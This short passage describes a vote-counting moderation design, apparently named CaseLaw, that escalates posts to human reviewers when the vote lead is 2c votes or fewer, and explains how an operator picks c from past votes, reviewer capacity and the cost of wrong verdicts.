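A system that counts votes can use the size of the lead instead. To guard against c corrupted cases, CaseLaw would send human reviewers every post where the lead is 2c votes or fewer. The operator can use past votes to estimate how many posts each value of c would send to reviewers, then choose c based on how many reviewers are available and how much harm a wrong verdict would do.
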